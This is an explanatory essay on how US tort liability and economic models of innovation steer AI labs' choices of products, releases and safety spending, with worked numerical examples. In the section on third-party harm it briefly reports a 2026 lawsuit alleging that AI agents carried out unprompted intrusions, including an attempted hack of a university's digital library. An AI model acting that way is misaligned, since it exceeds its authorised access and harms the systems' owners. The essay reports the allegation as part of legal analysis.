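# How liability rules shape which capabilities AI labs choose to build

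## Liability law and how it can reach an AI developer

Liability law determines who pays when an activity or a product injures someone. In the United States, most of it is tort law, which lets injured people sue for money over wrongs other than breaches of contract. State judges have made most of its rules, case by case. Besides compensating victims, the rules give a company that must pay for the harm it causes a reason to take more care, and sometimes a reason not to make the product at all.

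An AI lab with the staff and computing power for one new project this year could build a medical adviser that tells patients how to manage their drugs, build a coding tool for software companies, or improve a general model and sell access to it through an API. An API lets other firms' software use a model that stays on the provider's computers, and those firms adapt the model to their own products. All three projects might rest on the same underlying model, yet they expose the lab to different lawsuits. A bad drug schedule can kill the person who follows it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot designed the plan by which she came off her anti-seizure medication. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida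 pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Faulty code more often costs a business money, which is much harder to recover in tort. If the general model does harm inside another firm's product, the victim can sue both companies, and each can blame the other.

There is little direct evidence from the labs on whether differences like these steer what they build, so most answers come from economic models and from older industries, such as medical devices, vaccines and aircraft.

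### What a plaintiff has to prove

The default route to liability is negligence, which requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that this is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

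Duty is easy to establish when someone suffers physical harm. Everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that this duty does not come from a contract. A bystander who never used a chatbot can therefore sue the lab that built it. Breach means that the lab fell short of reasonable care. Courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of breach and give weight to a failure to follow industry standards, but a lab that complied with every regulation can still lose. If a patient is injured by following a chatbot's bad drug schedule, the injury is the damage. To prove causation, she must show that a careful lab's product would have spared her the injury, and that the lab's conduct is linked closely enough to the injury for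 a court to hold the lab responsible.

Breach is hard to prove because the lab holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff whose chatbot behaved outrageously will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but notes that having to look for it raises the cost of suing and lowers the settlement she can expect. He proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case decided in May 2025, a Georgia judge found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false output showed that it had not been negligent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Under a negligence rule, then, spending on safety can help a lab defend itself in court as well as make its product safer.

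Strict liability removes the question of carelessness. The version that matters most here is strict product liability, which makes producers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, and the plaintiff's task becomes proving a defect of one of three types:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million.
- A design defect affects every unit. Depending on the state, the plaintiff shows that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, or that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.
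- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that instructions or warnings could have reduced.

Manufacturing-defect claims fit AI poorly because everyone on a given version of a model uses the same trained parameters. The cover page of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, but no manufacturing-defect claim. Pleading both theories protects the plaintiff if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product.

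Design defects are the hard category, because a model that gives millions of answers will get some wrong however well the lab builds it. *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), a report with financial support from Google and Vodafone, suggests that courts may need to define a defect by a system's overall failure rate instead of by the individual error. An AI medical adviser that erred less often than the alternatives could pass such a test even if one of its errors killed someone. "Strict" liability is therefore a slightly misleading term, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mix of standards, some close to negligence, in proportions that differ by state.

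A separate form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Some scholars want to extend it to advanced AI, but courts rarely add new activities to this category. They also usually decline to apply it to manufacturers that no longer possess the dangerous object.

### From a lawsuit to an expected cost

A lab choosing between projects cares less about any single verdict than about what claims will cost on average. A simple version of the sum is:

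expected yearly cost = number of injuries × share of victims who sue × (legal costs per claim + share of claims settled × average settlement + share tried × chance of losing × average award)

In an invented example, the medical adviser seriously injures 200 people a year and one in twenty sues, which makes ten claims. Each claim costs $500,000 to defend. Nine settle for $2 million each. The tenth goes to trial, where the plaintiff has a 30 per cent chance of winning $10 million. The expected cost is $26 million, made up of $18 million in settlements, $5 million in legal costs and only $3 million in court awards.

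If the highest court in a large state then ruled that chatbots are products, and this doubled the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial to 60 per cent, settlements would rise too, because both sides bargain over the expected result of a trial. If the average settlement rose to $5 million, the lab's yearly cost would be $56 million, even though the adviser injured no more people than before and still only one case reached a jury.

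Van der Merwe and colleagues report that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that a claim can take years or even decades to reach one. Labs therefore have to estimate their liability under rules that courts have not yet written. The size of possible awards is also uncertain. Nippon Life, an insurer that is suing OpenAI over legal filings a claimant drafted with ChatGPT, wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. When losses are enormous, liability can fall short of the harm, because a firm cannot pay out more than it is worth (the judgment-proof problem) and judges sometimes find reasons to limit liability.

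### Is a chatbot a product?

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, who used the Character.AI chatbot app, killed himself. The company argued that strict product liability covers tangible goods and not software. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida rejected that argument and let the claim proceed. As Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains, the court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions within it.

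Trial courts have drawn a similar line between design and content in litigation over social media addiction. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a judge in that litigation also told jurors not to base liability on anything protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending this approach to chatbots.

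That reading may overstate what the law has settled. *Garcia* is one trial judge's decision at an early stage. The same court refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. The decision does not bind state courts, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. An answer is most likely to come from California, where a court coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases into one proceeding in February 2026, as the National Law Review reports. AI companies are contesting the point. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

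If the First Amendment protects what a chatbot generates, most tort claims over its words, including negligence claims, would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues for that protection. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by challenging a product's design rather than its content, but the two are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a social media feed. Infinite scrolling is separate from the posts in a feed, whereas a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user consists of what it tells the user.

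### When someone else does the harm

If a criminal uses the general model to write a computer worm, the lab will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts used to accept such arguments readily, but the modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Many AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people could misuse their models, and these warnings help a plaintiff show that the companies foresaw the danger.

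Foreseeability is a flexible concept, though, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. The same paper predicts that AI developers' liability will vary greatly from state to state, as gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings does.

American courts have not yet settled when a developer is liable for a user's crime, and several suits now raise the question. In one over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California, a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a user, her ex-boyfriend, who then harassed her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*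 (2026). These cases differ from the worm because the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot encouraged or shaped the wrongdoer's conduct, which is a stronger claim than that it supplied a tool.

It can also be hard to prove that an AI system in fact caused the harm. Many things contribute to a suicide, and someone whose bank login was stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Autonomous agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, raise the opposite difficulty: there may be no human wrongdoer. A California statute bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of unprompted intrusions by AI agents, including an alleged attempt to hack a university's digital library. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of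 the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders under a business-practices statute, and it will not settle what a developer owes in negligence to the owner of a hacked computer.

### Money lost without injury

Whether the developer owes a duty of care matters most for the coding tool, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a lab that carelessly releases an AI sales agent which then defrauds a customer. A human fraudster would be liable, but the software is not a legal person and the lab owed the customer no duty to prevent the loss, so nobody has to compensate the customer. He calls this a "remedial black hole." Current law does not close it, so he wants courts to require developers to take care that their agents do not do what would be a crime or an intentional tort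 if a person did it.

Product liability is unlikely to fill the gap everywhere, because some jurisdictions exclude certain kinds of harm. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defendants' side, cites a decision in which a plaintiff lost against the betting company DraftKings because New York product liability requires physical injury. Europe's 1985 Product Liability Directive set a similar limit. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) summarises it as covering death, personal injury and property damage but not immaterial harm.

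Plaintiffs with financial losses therefore sue on other grounds. Nippon Life sued OpenAI for unlicensed practice of law, interference with a contract and abuse of process, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports. OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Plaintiffs whose reputations are damaged can sue for defamation, with mixed results so far. OpenAI won *Walters*, but in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed an activist to proceed with claims over false statements by Google's chatbot, as Claims Journal (2026) reports.

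State governments can also sue AI developers. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and the main charge was unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The harms in those suits include poor tax advice as well as violence and suicide. As of late 2026, however, tort law still often imposes no duty of care on a lab whose product loses people money, although nobody seriously disputes that a lab has such a duty when its product causes physical injury.

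### Four decisions that liability could change

This lopsidedness gives a lab a reason to prefer some projects to others, and it could act on that reason at several points.

Liability risk could affect whether a lab develops a capability at all. For example, a lab might never train its model on clinical records, or might stop work on agents that operate other people's computers.

A general model usually has the capability anyway, but the lab still chooses which uses to support. It can market the model to programmers, forbid medical use in its terms, or train the model to refer users with questions about drug doses to a pharmacist. Restricting uses is cheaper and easier to reverse than leaving a capability undeveloped, so liability is likely to affect which uses labs support sooner than which capabilities they develop.

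The legal rules also depend on how a lab releases its model. It can run its own consumer app, sell API access to firms that build products on the model, or publish the model's trained parameters as open weights, which anyone can run or change. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it misses many open-weight releases, as well as models that are stolen or used only inside the lab. Negligence law still covers all of these. He also warns that stricter liability could distort developers' choices about "whether and how" to make powerful functions available, since a lab would pay for the harms of a release while many of the benefits went to others. This prediction is based on legal reasoning, not on data about what labs have done.

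Finally, the lab decides how much to spend on safety work such as testing, safeguards, monitoring, and research into why models fail. Liability might increase this spending, but it can also discourage a lab from looking for risks that it would then have to disclose in court. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to relying on tort law alone.

These decisions can interact to change a lab's work completely without changing its research budget. In the invented example, suppose the medical adviser would earn $100 million a year before claims, while the coding tool would earn $57 million and face $2 million in claims. Before the court ruling, the adviser is the better project because it would leave $74 million after claims, compared with $55 million for the coding tool. After the ruling, the adviser would leave only $44 million, so the lab builds the coding tool instead. It uses the same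 researchers and chips, and its total research spending doesn't change. The ruling has changed the direction of innovation, meaning which technologies firms try to develop.

The cost of making the adviser safer can also determine whether the ruling leads the lab to offer a safer medical product or none at all. Suppose a safety programme would halve the adviser's injuries and the resulting claims for $15 million a year. Before the ruling, it would save $13 million a year, less than it costs. After the ruling, it would save $28 million, and the adviser would net $57 million, more than the coding tool. If the programme cost $20 million instead, the adviser would net $52 million, less than the coding tool, and the lab would drop it.

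Total spending stays constant in this example because staff and chips are scarce and the lab has another good use for them. If liability made every project less profitable, investors might put in less money and the total would fall. But a study of total spending alone could miss liability's effect entirely. To detect a change in what firms build, researchers need data on which products firms patent, launch or abandon.

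## Economic models of liability and the choice of what to develop

The lab in the invented example switched from the medical adviser to the coding tool because a court ruling changed what each project would earn after liability claims. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) built a small model of this kind of research decision. In the model, liability discourages research into technologies that are riskier than the one a firm already uses and encourages research into safer ones, contrary to the common view that liability simply chills innovation.

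### A firm choosing its next technology

The model describes each technology i by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, b_i, is the profit that the firm expects from putting the technology into its product, before any claims. The second, r_i, is the probability that use of the product injures people. A third quantity, H, is the cost that the firm can expect once an injury has happened, and it is the same for every technology. H combines the chance that victims sue with what a suit costs the firm. Even full insurance would not reduce it to zero, because lawsuits also take up employees' time and damage reputations. After claims, a technology earns

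π_i = b_i − r_i·H

The term r_i·H corresponds to the $26 million in yearly claims that the medical adviser faced before the ruling.

The firm already sells a product that uses an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. It chooses x, the probability that its research succeeds, and pays x²/2 for it. Because of the square, each further point of probability costs more than the last: a 20 per cent chance of success costs 0.02 and a 40 per cent chance costs 0.08. If the research succeeds, the firm earns π_N. If it fails, the firm goes on earning π_O. Its expected profit is

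x·π_N + (1 − x)·π_O − x²/2

Raising x slightly swaps some of the old profit for the new, a gain of π_N − π_O for each unit of x. The cost of doing so is x for each unit, which is the slope of x²/2. The firm stops where gain and cost are equal, so the best effort is π_N − π_O. Written out in full,

x* = (b_N − b_O) − (r_N − r_O)·H

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm does no research on N at all.

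A higher H now reduces effort if the new technology is riskier than the old one (r_N > r_O), but increases effort if it is safer (r_N < r_O), because success would then free the firm from some of the claims on its old product.

In another invented example, with money in units of $100 million, a lab's old product has b = 0.30 and r = 0.10. A risky new technology has b = 0.70 and r = 0.40, and a safer new one has b = 0.40 and r = 0.02. The formula gives an effort of 0.40 − 0.30H on the risky technology and 0.10 + 0.08H on the safer one.

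| H | Effort on the risky technology | Effort on the safer technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1.33 | 0 | 0.21 |

The two efforts are equal when H is about 0.79, or $79 million, and the lab drops the risky technology when H reaches about 1.33, or $133 million. Substituting x* into expected profit shows that a project adds x*²/2 to what the lab would otherwise earn, so the project with the higher x* is also the more valuable one. A lab with room for only one project would therefore switch at 0.79. Just before and just after the switch, it spends about $1.3 million on research.

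For a start-up with no old product, b_O and r_O are both zero. Its effort is 0.70 − 0.40H on the risky technology and 0.40 − 0.02H on the safer one, so liability reduces both. The two efforts are still equal at H = 0.79, because an old product adds the same amount to each. Liability therefore steers start-ups and established firms in the same direction, but it increases research effort only at firms that can escape claims on an old product by developing a new one.

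The effect of liability also depends on how profitable the new technology is. Galasso and Luo point out that small changes in H will not stop a firm from developing a technology that earns far more than its existing one, unless the new technology is extremely risky. Liability affects the decision mainly when the profit gain is modest. If that holds for AI, a somewhat tougher rule would be unlikely to stop a lab from training its next general model, but it could stop the lab from adding a specialised medical product with thin margins.

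Customers' own liability can also affect research. Doctors buy medical devices and face malpractice suits, so a law that protects doctors can reduce their demand for devices that help them avoid accidents. Galasso and Luo extended the model to this setting and found that such a law could either raise or lower total research, depending on the technology already in use.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

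The basic model gives each technology a fixed risk, but real firms can spend money to make a product safer. Even without liability, they would have some reason to do so, since customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. That reason weakens when customers cannot judge the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, cites a result from the product-liability literature that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the efficient level. Liability therefore matters more for a product like a medical chatbot, since few patients could tell how often it gets a drug schedule wrong.

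Daughety and Reinganum (1992), in *Product Safety*, modelled a firm that does safety research and sells to buyers who know the product's price but not its risk. Each research trial costs a fixed amount and produces a design with a random probability of injury. The firm can either sell a design it has found or pay for another trial. Safer designs cost more per unit to make.

The outcome depends on whether the firm saves more in liability than it spends on making each unit safer. Suppose that reducing the probability of injury by one percentage point adds $20 to the cost of a unit. If the firm pays $5,000 per injury, the same reduction saves it $50 in expected claims, so it continues its research until it finds a design that is safe enough. If it pays only $1,000 per injury, the reduction saves $10 and the firm loses $10 on every unit. It may then do more research to find a *less* safe design.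 Daughety and Reinganum's example is a very safe drug made from a rare plant, whose maker looks for a cheaper synthetic version with worse side effects.

More research spending therefore does not always indicate greater safety. AI safety measures can also carry a per-unit cost. A lab that has a second model check every answer pays for extra computing each time, and weak liability gives it a reason to look for a way to do without the check.

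A firm with a safe product can try to signal that through its price. When liability exceeds the savings from a riskier design, the safe firm charges less than it would if buyers could see the risk. The low price attracts many customers and so exposes the firm to many possible claims, which the maker of a dangerous product could not afford. When liability is lower than those savings, the safe firm charges more and accepts fewer sales, which the maker of a risky product that costs less to produce would not want to do. In both cases, products are on average less safe than they would be if buyers could see the risk.

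Proving safety through low prices is expensive, and more so when very risky products are on the market, because the safe firm must cut its price further to stand apart from them. A firm that has not yet started its research would therefore prefer a minimum safety standard. A firm can also inform buyers by publishing test results. In a later model, *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2008) found that firms sometimes rely on price when disclosure would be better for society, or the reverse.

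The research part of this theory fits AI better than the pricing part. One subscription to a general AI model covers everything from recipes to chemotherapy, so buyers can learn little from its price about the safety of any single use. The 1992 economic model also has only one seller, so it leaves out competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that more competition leaves each firm with fewer sales from which to recover what it spent up front on safety research.

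### How much to let the AI do

Daughety and Reinganum assumed that claims could never bankrupt the firm. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, studied products for which that assumption fails. In their model, a firm sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car, and decides how much the AI does and how much it leaves to the user. Both the AI and the user can make mistakes that injure third parties. The AI also brings a small risk of harm too large for any firm to pay for. Since the firm ignores damage beyond what it could pay, it may give the AI too much autonomy.

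Chen and Hua propose making the firm pay more than the actual loss when its AI causes an ordinary accident. The extra payment stands in for the catastrophic harm the firm will never pay for. Suppose that every thousand decisions an AI agent makes on its own cause $2,000 of ordinary harm and $1,000 of expected catastrophic harm, of which the firm could pay only $200. If the law charged the firm $2,800 for the ordinary harm, its total bill would be the full $3,000, and it would let the agent make those decisions only if doing so was worth at least that amount.

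The surcharge can reduce research, because a firm that gives its AI less to do gains less from making it safer. Chen and Hua found that the surcharge can still benefit society.

Liability can still give a lab too little incentive to do research that targets catastrophic risk. If a lab's research would halve the harm from both ordinary accidents and catastrophes, the lab would save $1,500 per thousand decisions, exactly what society would save. If the research would halve only the catastrophic risk, society would save $500 but the lab only $100, because its payments for ordinary accidents would stay the same. Chen and Hua therefore conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

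The distinction matters for AI labs because much of their safety work targets rare disasters. Training a model to refuse to help build a biological weapon does little to protect a patient from a bad drug schedule. A surcharge on ordinary injuries would reward work on preventing drug schedule errors and leave work on weapons refusals to regulation or the lab's own judgement. The surcharge would also require new law in most cases, since American courts normally award more than the victim's loss only to punish egregious conduct.

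*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Hua, 2024), presented at a seminar, finds that the best level of liability differs for an AI and a human user even when their mistakes cause identical losses. This is partly because human users do not bring the same extreme risk as an AI.

### Waiting to enter the market

Liability can also change when a product appears. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) modelled a single firm that develops a self-driving car while other firms sell conventional ones. The firm builds up safety knowledge over time, decides when to launch, and pays a fixed share of the damage from every accident its cars cause. They based most of the other numbers on data from the American car market, including an accident rate for conventional cars of 7.4 per cent a year and average damage of about $39,000 per vehicle.

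Up to a limit of 29 per cent, making the firm pay a larger share of the damage eventually makes its cars safer. It also delays the launch, because the firm needs a safer car before it can cover its liability and still attract buyers. At 29 per cent, the launch comes after about seven years. Above that share, the firm never develops the car.

The delay also affects safety, because a firm gains from a safer car in proportion to the number it sells. Later and smaller sales therefore give it less reason to invest in safety in the early years. The firm with no liability has the most safety knowledge for the first eight years, and the firm with the 29 per cent share overtakes the others only after about 20 years. A lightly liable firm's first cars are considerably more dangerous than a heavily liable firm's, but it sells them earlier and improves them sooner. In this simulation the early costs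 of liability outweigh the later benefits, so the best policy under this kind of rule is to impose no extra liability on makers of self-driving cars.

Dawid and Muehlheusser lacked data on the cost of safety research and chose values that would produce a limit like the 29 per cent figure, so it does not estimate what a real carmaker could bear. Their firm develops the car at any level of liability if research is cheap enough, and never develops it if research is expensive enough. The model also has no rival developer that could launch first, whereas AI labs race each other to release models. Such competition would probably shorten the delay.

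The result also depends on how buyers respond to risk. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the firm invests in safety even without liability, because buyers who bear their own losses will pay more for a safer car. If buyers took those losses fully into account, moving liability to the firm would change only the price. The economists assume that buyers partly ignore large losses, for example because they are insured or could not pay. Liability then makes the firm account for the losses that buyers ignore, which improves safety in the long run but raises the price and shrinks the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similar conflict when a model provider is liable, because liability directly increases investment in safety but also lowers it by reducing profits.

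A negligence rule does better in this model. The firm pays for accidents only if its car falls short of a safety standard, so it has a strong reason to reach the standard early. Banning the sale of cars below a minimum level of safety has much the same effect. Negligence is already the default rule for AI developers in the United States, so this result is encouraging for them if courts set the standard sensibly.

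AI labs can also repair a product after release more easily than carmakers can. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) summarises an earlier model by Chen and Hua in which firms can invest in safety before selling a product or fix problems later. As liability increases in the model, investment before the sale first falls and then rises. A moderate increase in liability might therefore lead a lab to patch its AI models faster but test them less before release.

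### Courts that misjudge new products

All of this assumes that liability tracks risk. The basic model uses the same H for old and new technologies, so a safer product always faces lower expected claims. If courts treat new products more harshly, the formula needs two values:

x* = (b_N − b_O) − r_N·H_N + r_O·H_O

Liability then encourages the new technology only if r_N·H_N is smaller than r_O·H_O. In the worked example, the safer technology caused injuries a fifth as often as the old one, so liability would discourage it only if H_N were more than five times H_O. If the new technology were only 20 per cent safer, with r_N = 0.08, liability would discourage it if its cost per injury were more than 25 per cent higher.

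Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts are biased against innovation because they rely on custom, meaning what others in the field usually do, to decide whether a defendant was careless or a product defective. A firm that copies a conventional design can defend itself by showing that others use it, but an innovator can't, even if its design is better. They describe this as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for firms that replicate existing technology. They propose that courts either stop relying on custom or give innovations the same status as customary practice.

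The bias is probably weaker in ordinary negligence cases than this argument implies. In *Tort Law as a Public Good*, Hemel (2016) cites Judge Learned Hand's statement in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that custom is never the measure of negligence. The court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most other tugs had none. Under Hand's rule, firms that stick to old methods can still be found negligent, but a jury can also count a departure from custom against an innovator. For AI, much depends on which custom a court chooses, because an AI medical adviser looks unusual compared with doctors and pharmacists but ordinary compared with other chatbots.

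Some of the evidence for a bias against novelty comes from experiments. In one that Galasso and Luo describe, the economist Kip Viscusi found that judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Galasso and Luo also list hindsight bias, which makes accidents look more predictable in retrospect, and unpredictable punitive damages, which may vary more when jurors face an unfamiliar product. None of this measures how courts have treated AI systems.

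Lawsuits can also discourage a firm from replacing its old product. In the basic model, a firm that switches to a safer technology no longer faces claims over the old one. In practice, a redesign during a lawsuit can help the plaintiff argue that the original was defective, though states differ on whether a jury may hear such evidence. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be cautious about redesigning a product during litigation. Galasso and Luo's own data on medical devices nevertheless suggest that litigation leads to safer products.

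Developers might face an additional penalty for AI safety features. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) starts from a rule that makes producers strictly liable when a product malfunctions, meaning that it departs from what its maker evidently intended. A mechanical safety device that meets its specifications but fails to prevent an injury has not malfunctioned. But developers often define an AI safety feature by its goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any failure to prevent the harm then counts as a malfunction, and the developer is liable however carefully it built the feature. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax."

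In the model, adding a content filter lowers r but raises H. If the filter halves the injuries but more than doubles the cost of each one, the lab is better off without it. Geistfeld would remove this penalty by having courts ask whether the feature performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. He argues that courts could read the existing rule this way, and he wants them to do so before the problem discourages safety work.

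Courts can also misjudge risk because they lack information. When a patient gets worse after using an AI doctor, the cause might be the AI's advice, the patient's failure to follow it, or the disease. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that strong liability for AI errors works well if medical records let a court separate these causes. If the records are too coarse for that, every liability rule may fall short of the best outcome, because a payment large enough to make the developer careful also insures patients against their own carelessness.

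However, the developer designs the system that keeps those records, and may be tempted to design it for its own legal defense. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design." For instance, a lab could have its AI medical adviser issue and log a warning with every answer. This would help the lab in court even if no patient read the warnings, so liability would have changed the product without making it safer.

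### Benefits that go to other people

Even if courts measured harm perfectly, liability could discourage useful technology, because developers rarely receive the full value of what they build. An AI medical adviser that catches a dangerous drug combination might save a subscriber's life while earning its developer only $20 a month. If the adviser instead causes a death, a court may order the developer to pay for the whole loss. Ramakrishnan's worry about decisions to release AI systems rests on the same imbalance.

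The basic model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the lab in the worked example captures half of the benefit its products create and pays for all the harm. The value to society is then 1.40 for the risky technology, 0.80 for the safer one and 0.60 for the old product. Suppose also that each injury costs 1.33, the point at which the lab abandons the risky technology.

| | Effort on the risky technology | Effort on the safer technology |
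|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Lab that pays for all harm | 0 | 0.21 |
| Lab that pays for no harm | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Full liability leads the lab to do too little research on both technologies, including none on one that is worth developing. In this example, complete immunity happens to restore the right effort on the risky technology, but it pushes effort on the safer one further below the ideal. Under immunity, the lab would also make the same choices if the risky technology were much more dangerous. A grant or prize that paid the lab for the benefits it does not capture would correct the effort on both technologies and preserve the lab's reason to avoid harm. But a government would have to estimate those benefits, which might be harder than estimating injuries.

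The case for over-deterrence also assumes that the lab pays for all the harm. If the lab captured half of the benefit and paid for half of the harm, both parts of the formula would halve. The lab would put half the ideal effort into every project, but it would still rank the projects correctly and drop only those that society should want dropped. Liability causes too much caution when a lab pays for a larger share of the harm than it receives of the benefit, and too little when it pays for a smaller share.

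For AI, the balance between a developer's share of the liability and its share of the benefit is likely to differ between products. The developer of a coding tool may pay for almost none of the harm it causes, because most of that harm is financial, while the developer of a medical adviser is more exposed to liability. A lab that publishes open weights collects little from the people who run its model, so even a modest share of liability could exceed its share of the benefit. These are deductions from the economic model, which takes both shares as given.

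Safer technologies also have benefits that their developers do not capture. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose failure could injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. If those strangers can sue the manufacturer, preventing their injuries saves it money, so liability brings the firm's gains closer to society's. Liability does not do this for the benefits that rival labs get by copying a safety technique for free.

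Changing the liability rule is unlikely to solve all of these problems at once. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, modelled a single firm whose robots can run autonomously or under human control. Both negligence and strict liability led the firm and its users to take the right precautions once the robots were in use, but under either rule the firm could spend too much or too little on developing them. It spent the ideal amount only when both the firm and its users were strictly liable, a regulator set the quantity sold, and the firm charged each customer the most that customer would pay. The last condition lets the firm capture the whole benefit to its buyers, which an AI lab charging a flat subscription cannot do.

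## Economic models of who pays in the AI supply chain

In most of the economic models so far, one firm builds a product and sells it to the user. Many AI products involve more parties. For example, a model provider trains a general model and sells API access to a downstream firm, which builds a tool that summarises patients' records for a doctor. The provider can train a more accurate model, the downstream firm can test it on real records, and the doctor can compare a summary with the file. Whoever has to pay when a bad summary injures a patient has a direct reason to take care, while the cost affects the others only through their prices and contracts with one another.

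According to the standard theory, described in an encyclopedia article on FindLaw, sellers include their liability costs in the price, so buyers pay for the protection they get. Econlib reports that vaccine manufacturers, for example, shifted most of their liability costs to buyers. Whom the victim sues matters little if prices pass the cost to everyone who could prevent the harm. Prices fail to do this when buyers cannot see how safe a product is, when the liable firm cannot pay, or when the product has no price.

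### A request that sells for a dollar

In an invented example, a downstream firm sells each answer from its AI tool for $1.00. It pays $0.40 to the model provider as an access fee, and the other $0.60 covers its own costs. One answer in 100,000 injures a third party, who loses $10,000, so the expected harm is $0.10 per answer. Every victim sues and wins, lawsuits cost nothing, and competition keeps prices equal to costs.

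The customer pays $1.10 whether the law makes the provider or a solvent downstream firm pay. A liable provider raises its access fee from $0.40 to $0.50, while a liable downstream firm adds the $0.10 to its own price. If the downstream firm is instead a wrapper with so few assets that it can pay only $2,000 of each $10,000 award, its expected cost is $0.02 per request. It then charges $1.02, and the victims bear the other $0.08.

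| Who pays | Access fee | Customer's price | Harm left with victims | Saving in claims if injuries halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $0.50 | $1.10 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Solvent downstream firm | $0.40 | $1.10 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Wrapper that can pay $0.02 | $0.40 | $1.02 | $0.08 | $0.01 |

Suppose the provider could halve injuries with extra safety training that costs $0.03 per request. A liable provider would do the training because it would save $0.05 in claims. A solvent downstream firm that could tell the model was safer would pay up to $0.05 more for it, so the provider would do the training in that case too. The wrapper would save only $0.01, so it would refuse to pay the extra $0.03. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a general version of this result, in which firms that bear only a fraction of the harm from the AI they deploy do too little to verify its work.

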